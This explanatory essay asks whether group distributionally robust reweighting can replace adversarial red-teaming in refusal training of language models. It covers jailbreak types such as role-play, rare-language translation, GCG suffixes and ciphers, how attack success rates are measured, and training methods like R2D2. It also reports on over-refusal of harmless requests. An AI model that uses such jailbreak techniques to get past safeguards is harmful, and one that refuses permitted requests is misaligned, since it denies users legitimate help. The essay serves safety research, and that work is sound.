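# Can group distributionally robust training replace adversarial red teaming of language models?

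## Refusal training and the two ways to prepare for the worst case

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Developers apply it after pretraining the model on a very large body of text, because a pretrained model will often go along with a harmful request. Refusal training works well when the request is plainly worded and less well when someone has disguised it.

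Two kinds of method are meant to close that gap. Reweighting gives more weight to the training examples on which the model does worst, and its best-known form is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Attacker-in-the-loop training adds red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, to the training process by having an attacker keep producing new inputs against the model while it learns. Because reweighting needs no attacker, it would be convenient if it could replace attacker-in-the-loop training.

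### How refusal training works

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual recipe as a mix of two techniques. Supervised fine-tuning uses harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the model's parameters until each token of those refusals (a word or a piece of one) becomes probable. In preference optimization, people or another model compare answers to the same request, and training moves the model toward the preferred answer. Ordinary fine-tuning is average-loss training, which minimizes the mean loss over the examples and weights each one equally. The loss is a number that grows as the model departs from the wanted answer.

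The safety data in *Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) consist of 2,500 openly harmful requests and 2,500 harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects, with no disguised requests. Training a 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek family on these data cut its rate of problematic answers on one safety benchmark from about 59% to 38%, but the rate stayed at 83% on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised requests. A smaller Qwen model did a little better on WildJailbreak, where its rate fell from 82% to 74%.

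The harmless half of such a data set is meant to limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. A question about how to stab a balloon is a standard test. In the DeepSeek case, refusals of harmless questions still rose from 4.8% to 7.6%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to training, where the model learns to associate refusal with harmless phrases that happen to occur in harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each training answer into a refusal statement and a reason, and finds that training on the reasons alone reduces false refusals and rarely makes the model less safe. Any safety score needs to be reported with the over-refusal rate, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

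Disguise works so well partly because refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues found that a Llama 2 chat model opened with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology on 96.1% of harmful test requests. When they made the version without safety training begin its answers with an apology and a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Conversely, once a safety-trained model has begun to comply, little in its training leads it back to refusing.

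OpenAI has moved away from a strict choice between complying and refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show its o3 model fully answering a technical question about pyrotechnics, then refusing when the same question is worded slightly more suspiciously. For GPT-5, the company rewarded answers that were helpful within safety limits, judging the output more than the user's apparent intent. GPT-5 is still trained to refuse some requests, and disguised requests remain a problem.

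### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks present the request as fiction or use persuasion, some translate it into a language with little safety training data, and some add strings of characters found by automated search. Others are written by a second language model that revises the request after each failure.

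The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge scores as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. A lower ASR indicates a safer model, but the rate depends heavily on how the test was run.

One hidden choice is the number of tries per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that ASR counts a request as answered however many attempts it took. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. They examine one published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack had 392 tries per request and the older one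 had one, so the gap is weak evidence about which attack is better.

The judge can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. Matching refusal phrases gave an ASR of 96.0%, while a language-model judge gave 2.7%. They read 50 answers from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but doesn't help an attacker. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, used the judges from five benchmarks to score answers to the prompts from each one. For one prompt set, its own judge rated about 97% of the answers unsafe, while another judge rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

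Some of this is disagreement about what counts as harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 don't define it. They also ran eight judges on identical outputs from a weak attack on two models. The judges' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while human labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, although the human labels showed little difference between the models.

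Studies disagree on how often judges are plainly wrong. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 answers. The widely used HarmBench classifier agreed with the labels 88.3% of the time, and the best judge 92.3%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports accuracy near chance, as low as 45% for the HarmBench classifier in one setting. But its human labellers saw only answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. That probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it, because the best judge still reached 95.2% on Mu's second data set, which also excludes refusals. Judges seem decent on a mixed batch of answers and unreliable on the contested ones, which often decide a comparison.

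For comparing two ways of training a model, the worst situation is a judge whose errors differ between the models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR, for one try per request, as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the first model, the reported ASR is 46%. With 90% and 30% on the second, it is 60%. The models are equally safe and look 14 points apart. Different training can easily change the style of a model's answers, so a comparison of reweighting with attacker-in-the-loop training would need the judge's error rates for each model separately.

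Sampling error is another problem. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common test sets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that some studies use as few as 40. With 75 successes in 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The interval is wider for subsets of a test. At least one benchmark has only ten prompts per category, and five successes in ten prompts give an interval of roughly 19% to 81%.

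### What an average can hide

Subsets matter because a model can have a low average failure rate and still fail on almost every request in one subset. In a hypothetical test, a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests, most in English and a few in a language that the training data barely cover.

| Group | Requests | Harmful answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 960 | 10 | 1.0% |
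| Rare language | 40 | 38 | 95.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

An average failure rate of 4.8% would sound reassuring, even though a speaker of the rare language could get the model to comply with almost any harmful request. If further training removed all ten English failures, the average would fall to 3.8% without making the model any safer in the rare language.

Real figures can show this pattern, but they need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models answered 31% to 52% of supposedly harmful requests without any attack, with rates of 80% to 94% in some categories. Many of the requests in the categories they examined were not really harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering such a request is not a failure, and extra refusal training on that category would mostly produce over-refusal.

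### Two meanings of "worst case"

In the table, the worst case is the row for the part of the existing data on which the model does worst. Anyone with the data and a trustworthy judge can find it. "Worst case" can also mean the worst input anyone could write. Nobody can list all possible inputs, so we can only search for the worst one, and a failed search proves little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about red teaming, where finding no risks does not show that the risks are low.

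Someone could write any request in the data, so the worst possible failure is at least as bad as the worst failure in the data. It could be worse, because a model that refuses every request in both rows of the table could still comply with a request disguised in a way that the tester never tried.

Reweighting addresses the worst part of the existing data by changing how much each training example counts, without adding new requests. Group DRO uses labelled groups, such as harm categories, languages or types of jailbreak, and shifts training toward whichever group currently has the highest loss. Hard-example upweighting needs no group labels and favours individual examples with high loss. In the invented case, either method could give the rare language far more weight than its 4% share, provided that the training set also contains such requests.

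Attacker-in-the-loop training trains a model against the worst input that a search can find. An attacker, which may be a person, another language model or a numerical procedure, looks for inputs that defeat the model. The developer trains the model to refuse them, and the attacker then searches again on the changed model. A fixed collection of old jailbreaks (static attack data) cannot adapt to the changed model in this way. Even with repeated searches, the model may remain vulnerable to inputs that the attacker is not equipped to find.

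Models learn more than their data contain, so the matter isn't settled even though reweighting looks like the weaker tool by construction. Wang and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model on trick questions, almost none of them about safety, before giving it safety training. On WildJailbreak, 73% of its answers were then problematic, compared with 83% after safety training alone. Data without jailbreaks can evidently give some protection against jailbreaks. How far that protection extends, and whether reweighting can extend it further, are empirical questions.

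### Three jobs of red teaming

The word "replace" also needs care, because red teaming does more than supply training data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one exercise at Anthropic that was meant to "discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs. In it, 324 crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models and tried to make them behave badly, producing 38,961 attacks. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic trained a scoring model on those choices and used it to build safer versions of its assistant, which the workers also attacked.

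Finding failures is the oldest of these jobs. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) partly automated it by having one model write test cases for another. People still have a role when nobody has defined the harm yet. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, gives the example of models that may have become more persuasive than earlier chatbots. Benchmarks cover harms that somebody has already defined, so the team had to work out how the new ability might be misused. Reweighting can show a developer which group is doing badly, but only among the groups that somebody thought to collect data for.

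Chouldechova and colleagues warn against confusing measuring safety with finding failures. A single jailbreak proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how common it is. A developer who trained a model by reweighting would still need attacks, preferably ones adapted to that model, to measure its safety.

The last of the three jobs, supplying training data, is the only one where reweighting can compete directly with red teaming. Even there it can compete only partly, because someone has to collect the examples before anyone can reweight them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 22 practitioners, describes red-teaming data sets as material for both evaluating and improving models, and stresses that the choice of prompts determines which harms are examined. A group DRO run on such a data set would therefore still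 depend on red teaming, though it would appear not to.

The evidence on this narrower comparison is mostly indirect. No study seems to have trained the same model both ways with equal compute and then attacked both versions with methods that neither saw in training. Existing experiments change the weights, change the attacker, or test on attacks left out of training. They appear below in that order, after an explanation of how each method works and what it can guarantee in theory. The last topic before the conclusion is what red teams find that training data do not contain.

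## How reweighting chooses what to train on

Reweighting changes the quantity that training minimizes. If ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example *i* out of *n*, average-loss training minimizes

(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / *n*.

A type of jailbreak that makes up 1% of the data therefore gets 1% of the weight, however badly the model does on it.

### The group DRO objective

Group DRO replaces the mean over examples with a maximum over groups. Most later work builds on the version by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It looks for the model parameters θ that solve

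min over θ of [ max over *g* of L(*g*, θ) ],

where L(*g*, θ) is the expected loss on group *g*. In practice that means the mean loss over the training examples in the group. The size of a group drops out of the objective, so ten examples in a rare language can matter as much as 900 in English. Progress on any group other than the worst one doesn't lower the objective at all.

The same objective has a second form, which the training algorithm uses. Give each group a weight *q*(*g*), with no weight negative and all of them adding up to 1. The objective is then

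min over θ of [ max over *q* of the sum of *q*(*g*) × L(*g*, θ) ].

The two forms agree because a weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest loss, and equals it when the worst group has all the weight.

In the second form, the method takes the worst case over every possible mixture of the existing groups, including one that consists entirely of translated requests. This collection of data distributions is called the uncertainty set. Sagawa and colleagues built theirs from groups because broader sets, such as every distribution within some distance of the training data, can improve a model's performance on implausible cases but worsen it on likely ones.

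### One update, step by step

The developer starts with a weight for each group, usually the same for all, and repeats five steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

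Steps 3 and 4 raise the weighted loss by moving weight to the groups with high loss, and step 5 lowers it by improving the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) first sketches a cruder procedure that finds the worst group and trains only on it. Sagawa and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm of this kind was unstable in some settings, and that changing the weights gradually helped. The running time with these weight updates is within 5% of that of ordinary training.

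Suppose a training set holds 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Most are direct, some are disguised as role-play, and a few are translations into a rare language. The mean loss is 0.155. The table shows one weight update, starting from equal weights, with a step size of 1.

| Type of request | Examples | Loss | exp(loss) | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 900 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
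| Role-play | 90 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Translated | 10 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

For simplicity, the table updates all three groups at once, using the form of the rule that Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) give in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the weight of the translated prompts to 0.93, and it would keep approaching 1 until the model improved on them. Step sizes in practice are much smaller. For speech recognition, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) tried 0.001 and 0.0001 in *CTC-DRO*, at which a shift of this size would take a thousand updates or more.

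After the single update in the table, each translated prompt counts about 600 times as much as each direct request. The method is designed to shift weight this way, but a large model can easily memorize ten examples.

### Why group DRO needed regularization

Memorization was the main obstacle in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. These date from 2019 and used classification tasks unrelated to safety, so they are useful mainly as history. One task, Waterbirds, is to tell whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so a model can do well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The second task, CelebA, is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. The third, MultiNLI, is to judge whether one sentence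 contradicts another, where a model may rely on words like "never" even though they are an unreliable clue.

With standard settings, the models fitted the training data almost perfectly, and group DRO then made little difference on two of the three tasks. On CelebA, test accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with both average-loss training and group DRO. On MultiNLI, it was 65.7% with average-loss training and 66.4% with group DRO. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised it from 60.0% to 76.9%.

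Once the loss on every training example is close to zero, so is the largest group loss, and the group weights hardly matter. In the three-group example, a model that had memorized the ten translated prompts would have no loss on them, so step 3 would multiply their weight by exp(0), which is 1. The model might still give a harmful answer to a new translated prompt.

Sagawa and colleagues got around this by stopping the models from fitting the data perfectly. They either added a much stronger penalty on large parameter values or stopped training early. On CelebA with the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% for average-loss training and 86.7% for group DRO. Stopping early gave even wider gaps, such as 6.7% against 86.0% on Waterbirds, but these flatter group DRO, because average-loss training did far worse there than it did when it ran to completion. A fairer comparison lets each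 method use its best settings:

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

The gains over average-loss training are 28, 41 and 11 points, in line with the "10–40" in the paper's abstract, while average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. As the middle row shows, most of the gain on the two image tasks came from drawing each group equally often, without adaptive weights. The adaptive weights made a large difference only on MultiNLI. Researchers studying group DRO for refusals should therefore include equal sampling as a baseline, or they may credit the algorithm with gains that come from balancing the groups.

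Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is now the size of the group and C is a constant to tune. With C = 1, this would add 0.32 to the loss for the translated prompts in the example and only 0.03 to the loss for the direct requests. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

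How much of this carries over to refusal training is unclear. Developers often fine-tune language models for only a few passes over the data, which is already a form of early stopping. But a few passes could be enough to memorize a group of ten examples when each has hundreds of times the usual weight.

### Upweighting without group labels

Labelling every example with its group is expensive, and it requires knowing which groups matter. Hard-example upweighting uses the losses of individual examples instead.

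The bluntest version minimizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of the examples. Formally it is the largest weighted loss obtainable when no example may have a weight above 1/(α*n*). Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, also give an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

CVaR = min over *t* of [ *t* + (1/α) × mean of max(ℓᵢ − *t*, 0) ].

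Here *t* is a loss threshold, and examples below it contribute nothing. In the example, setting α to 10% selects the ten translated prompts and all 90 role-play prompts, giving a CVaR of 0.65. Setting α to 1% selects only the translated prompts, giving a CVaR of 2.0. If α is no larger than the share of the smallest group, CVaR is at least as high as the worst group's loss, even without group labels. But without those labels, nobody knows the right α.

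A smoother version lets the weights move away from equality but charges for the distance. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a given model, the weights *q*ᵢ are those that maximize

sum of *q*ᵢℓᵢ − τ × KL(*q*, equal weights),

where τ is a positive number called the temperature. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight equal to a common constant, because the weights have to add up to 1, makes *q*ᵢ proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ). Putting these weights back into the expression gives the quantity that training minimizes:

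τ × log[ mean of exp(ℓᵢ/τ) ].

This is the log-sum-exp form. It approaches the mean loss as the temperature rises and the largest loss as the temperature falls to zero. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) studies the same formula with 1/τ in place of the temperature. It proves, for a class of simple models, that lowering the temperature never raises the trained model's largest loss and never lowers its mean loss, so the temperature controls the tradeoff between the two. In the example, the mean loss is 0.155 and the largest is 2.0, and the formula gives 0.20 at temperature 1 and 0.87 at temperature 0.25.

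Some methods limit how far the weights on training examples may move, and that limit determines the temperature. WARDEN, from *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), applies this approach to examples that an attacker has already altered and adds an extra penalty. Its results belong with the experiments on changing the weights.

The next table compares the shares of the total weight in the example.

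| Method | Direct | Role-play | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Group DRO, after one update | 11% | 16% | 73% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| KL weighting, temperature 1 | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| KL weighting, temperature 0.25 | 4% | 2% | 94% |

KL weighting at temperature 1 and group DRO with step size 1 both multiply the weight of a translated prompt by 7.39. Translated prompts end up with 6% of the total weight under KL weighting and 73% under group DRO, because KL weighting starts from their 1% share of the data while group DRO starts with a third for each group. KL weighting also recomputes its weights from the current losses each time, whereas group DRO updates its previous weights.

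Suppose a fourth type of disguise, requests written in cipher, has no examples in the data. Its share is zero in every row and at any temperature, because zero times any factor is zero. A developer could add a cipher group to the list for group DRO, but there would be no loss to compute and nothing to train on. Any protection against ciphers would have to come from what the model learns from the other three types.

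### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposes an even simpler, two-stage method. The first stage trains a model normally, stops early and lists the training examples it gets wrong. The second stage trains a new model with each listed example repeated a fixed number of times. For refusals, an error could be a harmful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. If the first model failed on all ten translated prompts and on 30 of the role-play prompts, repeating each failure 20 times would raise the translated prompts from 1% of the data to about 11%.

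Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the three earlier tasks and on CivilComments, where the task is to tell whether an online comment is toxic.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
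| Group DRO, with labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Training twice closed about three quarters of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO, and CVaR did much worse. One likely reason is that CVaR reselects the worst examples at every step, and on Waterbirds its selection swung between the rare group and the others. Training twice keeps its first-stage list fixed, and that list included 87.5% of the rare group. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues refreshed the list every 10 passes over the data and 88.6% when they refreshed it every 50.

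Only 19% of the Waterbirds examples on the first-stage list belonged to the worst group, though that was about 16 times the group's share of the data. Replacing each listed example with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by less than a point. So on this task the method seems to have worked as a rough way of finding neglected groups.

Methods that train without group labels still depended on them for choosing settings. Liu and colleagues tuned every method by its worst-group accuracy on a small labelled validation set. When they tuned by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both below average-loss training. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled examples were enough, but half as many lowered worst-group accuracy by about 11 points. For refusal training, the equivalent would be a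 modest, labelled collection of the jailbreaks that matter.

### Where groups could come from in safety data

Harm category is the obvious choice for defining groups, since many safety data sets already record it, but categories help only if the data cover them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models, suggests that safety data concentrate on well-publicized harms and contain too little about others, such as abuse aimed at disabled people. The audit inferred this from the models' behavior and did not inspect their training data.

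Language is another natural way to group training examples. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss, but a high loss doesn't always mean poor performance. Bartelds and colleagues trained speech recognition models on several languages, with one group per language. Spanish recordings tended to be long, and the models' loss grew with length, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though it was among the languages the models recognized best. Something similar could happen with refusals. A model may have a high loss on refusals in a rare language because it writes that language badly, even if it reliably declines the request.

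To fix this, they computed the losses on batches of similar total length and divided each group's loss by its current weight plus a constant before the update. With a constant of 0.5, the loss is divided by about 1.5 for a group that already has nearly all the weight and by about 0.5 for a group with almost none. This slows the build-up of weight on one group. The two changes reduced the error rate on the worst language by up to 47% and also lowered the average error. *STaR-DRO* (2026) is similarly designed to single out persistently hard groups while leaving some weight on moderately hard ones.

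Grouping by type of attack would separate direct requests, role-play, translation and so on, as in the example. These groups can overlap with the others, because one prompt may be a translated role-play about weapons. Liu and colleagues note that group DRO isn't designed for overlapping groups, and on CivilComments they replaced 16 overlapping groups with four separate ones. The usual alternative is to make a group of every combination, but the number of examples in each group shrinks quickly. Ten harm categories, five languages and six types of attack make 300 groups. A safety set of 5,000 examples, the size Wang and colleagues used, would have fewer than 17 in each on average, and many groups would be empty.

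The group labels don't have to be perfect. In a test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for average-loss training. But wearing lipstick is closely correlated with sex in photographs of celebrities. A safety team that had overlooked a type of jailbreak might have no label that correlates as closely with it.

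A developer can also measure which examples are fragile. Chen and colleagues wanted to protect a model's refusals against later fine-tuning on harmful data. They fine-tuned a trial copy on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful data and checked its answers to the safety examples during training. Any example whose answer turned from safe to harmful at least once went into a "vulnerable" group, and the rest formed the other group. This method needs no human labels, but the developer has to simulate an attack before the reweighting can begin, and groups found with one kind of attack may not suit another.

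Groups can also change during training. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by how often the model has recently solved them and regroup them as the model improves. This form of group DRO raised the share of problems solved within eight tries by about 11% on average across three model sizes, relative to a method that treats all problems alike. A safety version could group requests by how often the model answers them harmfully. The groups would then follow the model's current weaknesses without attack-type labels, but errors by whichever judge scored the answers would carry over into the grouping.

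### A group for harmless requests that sound alarming

In all the examples so far, the correct response is a refusal, so a model could satisfy any of these objectives by refusing everything. Adding a group of harmless requests on alarming subjects, paired with helpful answers, would penalize this. Suppose that after some training the loss on the translated prompts has fallen to 0.8, but the model has begun to refuse questions about stabbing balloons, and the loss on the harmless group has risen to 1.5. The next update, again with step size 1, multiplies the weight of the translated prompts by 2.2 and the weight of the harmless group by 4.5. Weight keeps shifting toward the harmless requests until the model answers them again.

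One such group may not be enough if the disguises appear only on harmful requests. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained on such data may learn to refuse role-play itself. The paper applied the same seven kinds of disguise to 250 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. Even with the harmless examples, fine-tuning alone raised a Qwen model's refusal of difficult harmless requests in one benchmark from 25.7% to 69.7%. A further method, which penalized the model for treating versions of the same request differently and pushed harmful and harmless requests apart, lowered that rate to 17.4%. It also raised refusal of reworded harmful requests from 22.1% to 46.7%. On a Llama model, however, the same method increased over-refusal from 30.9% to 38.9%.

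The work by Wu and colleagues suggests how to define the groups, though it didn't test reweighting because they changed the data and the loss. Sagawa and colleagues made a group for each combination of misleading feature and correct label, such as landbirds on water backgrounds. The equivalent here would be separate groups for harmful and harmless role-play, and likewise for each other disguise. A model that refused all role-play would then have a high loss on the harmless role-play group.

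Comparing losses is a bigger problem here because refusals tend to open with the same few words, while helpful answers vary more and are harder to predict word for word. The group of harmless requests may therefore keep a higher loss even when the model answers them all well. Group DRO would then keep adding weight to that group at the expense of the jailbreaks. A developer could subtract an estimate of the lowest achievable loss from each group's loss, but Bartelds and colleagues found this minimum difficult to estimate for speech, and it is unlikely to be much easier to estimate for open-ended answers.

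### How mislabelled examples attract weight

Safety data contain errors. A harmless question may be labeled harmful, or a harmful request may be paired with an answer that complies. A model that behaves correctly has a high loss on such an example, so a reweighting method treats it as one the model still needs to learn.

The effect can be extreme when the weights go to individual examples. Suppose that one of the 900 direct requests is paired with a wrong answer and has a loss of 4.0. It gets about 4% of the total weight at temperature 1 and more than 99% at temperature 0.25, which leaves almost none for the ten translated prompts. Averaging over a large group dilutes the same error, so the mean loss on the direct requests would rise only from 0.100 to 0.104. In the smaller translated group, one such error would raise the mean from 2.0 to 2.2.

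Zhai and colleagues showed the problem on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and a related method did worse there than average-loss training, even on the worst-off demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Both became stable and accurate after Zhai and colleagues removed 1,000 high-loss examples from the 5,049 in the training set. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, which hurt average-loss training only slightly but made the two robust methods much worse. The second result is more convincing because the flipped labels were known to be errors, whereas the first removal may also have taken out some correct but difficult examples. *Contextures* (2025), which presents the same experiments, acknowledges the objection that high-loss examples aren't necessarily outliers.

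The proposed solution, DORO, ignores a small fraction of the examples with the highest loss in each batch and applies the robust objective to the rest. It improved accuracy and stability on the original data. It would be risky for refusal training, though, because ignoring the 1% of examples with the highest loss in the three-group data set would remove all ten translated prompts, which are the examples that reweighting should help.

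Li and colleagues offer a compromise with two levels of weighting. The weights can favour examples with a low loss within each group, so that isolated errors lose influence, while still favouring groups with a high loss overall. A wrong label among the direct requests would then have little effect, and the translated prompts would keep their priority as a group. This again requires group labels, and it fails if most of a small group is mislabelled. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that many attempts to combine the two kinds of robustness lose desirable properties or lack guarantees that the solution can be computed efficiently.

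A mislabelled request and a jailbreak that the model hasn't yet learned to refuse can both have a high loss, so somebody has to read the examples with the largest weights to tell them apart. For the translated prompts, that person has to know the language.

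## How training with an attacker works

Attacker-in-the-loop training searches altered versions of each request for the worst case. An attacker that can write in cipher could therefore supply the cipher examples that reweighting cannot create.

### The min-max objective

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from an objective that is standard in image classification:

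min over θ of the mean over *i* of [ max over δ in T(*x*ᵢ) of ℓ(θ, *x*ᵢ + δ, *y*ᵢ) ].

In refusal training, *x*ᵢ is a harmful request, *y*ᵢ is the refusal that should follow it, δ is an alteration to the request, and T(*x*ᵢ) is the set of alterations the attacker may make. The inner step searches for the alteration that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered request. Training repeats both steps on the updated model.

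Group DRO averages the loss within each group, then takes the maximum across groups. Training with an attacker takes the maximum loss over altered versions of each request, then averages across requests. Each request therefore keeps its weight of 1/*n* however badly the model does on the altered version, so a language with 1% of the requests still gets 1% of the weight. A method can also use both maxima, as Zhang and colleagues do in WARDEN.

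The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, so a search can't try them all, and training uses the worst alteration it finds. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) divides jailbreaks into those that change individual tokens and those that change the whole prompt, and describes the search for either kind as computationally intensive. The main designs differ in which alterations they allow and how they search for them.

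### Toward the refusal, away from the harmful answer

An attack on an image classifier only has to cause a wrong answer. An attack on a language model usually aims at a particular harmful answer, such as one that begins by agreeing to the request. The inner search therefore tries to make that answer as probable as possible. Training then minimizes the sum of two terms:

- toward loss = −log P(refusal | altered request)
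- away loss = log P(harmful answer | altered request)

This is no longer strictly a min-max problem, because the attacker's objective involves only the harmful answer, while training also raises the probability of the refusal.

Suppose an attack leaves the model with a 30% chance of giving the refusal and a 60% chance of giving the harmful answer. The toward loss is 1.20 and the away loss is −0.51. If training moves the chances to 90% and 2%, the losses fall to 0.11 and −3.91. The away loss has no lower bound, so cutting the harmful answer from 2% to 1% lowers it by as much as cutting it from 60% to 30%. Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-off values to keep training from lowering either loss too far.

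An earlier method used −log(1 − P) for the away loss, where P is the probability of the harmful answer. This loss flattens out near zero once the harmful answer is improbable. Xhonneux and colleagues could not find a model that was both robust and useful when they tried this loss with their own attacks, even though it seems safer.

These methods usually add a utility loss to limit over-refusal. This is the ordinary loss on harmless requests paired with helpful answers. It serves the same purpose as the group of harmless requests in group DRO, but its weight is fixed.

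### Searching over words

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the earlier method, R2D2. Its attacker is an automated search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which appends a string of tokens to a request and repeatedly changes them to make a chosen harmful answer more probable. The resulting strings are often gibberish. Finding one for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre GPU.

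R2D2 saves time by never starting from scratch. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and repeats four steps:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Train the model on them with the toward, away and utility losses.
4. After every 50 updates, replace 20% of the pool with fresh prompts to keep the attacks varied.

The run lasted 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight GPUs. Finding eight new attacks for every update would have required 4,000 searches of 20 minutes each, or about a week on the same GPUs.

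Saving computation in this way makes the attacker weaker. Over 500 updates, each place in the pool gets about 110 search steps in total, and replacing prompts loses some of that progress. An attack at test time may take 500 steps on a single prompt. R2D2 also searches only for strings to add to a request. Mazeika and colleagues found smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG, such as those that use another language model to rewrite the request, and suggested training against several kinds of attack.

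### Continuous attacks on the prompt

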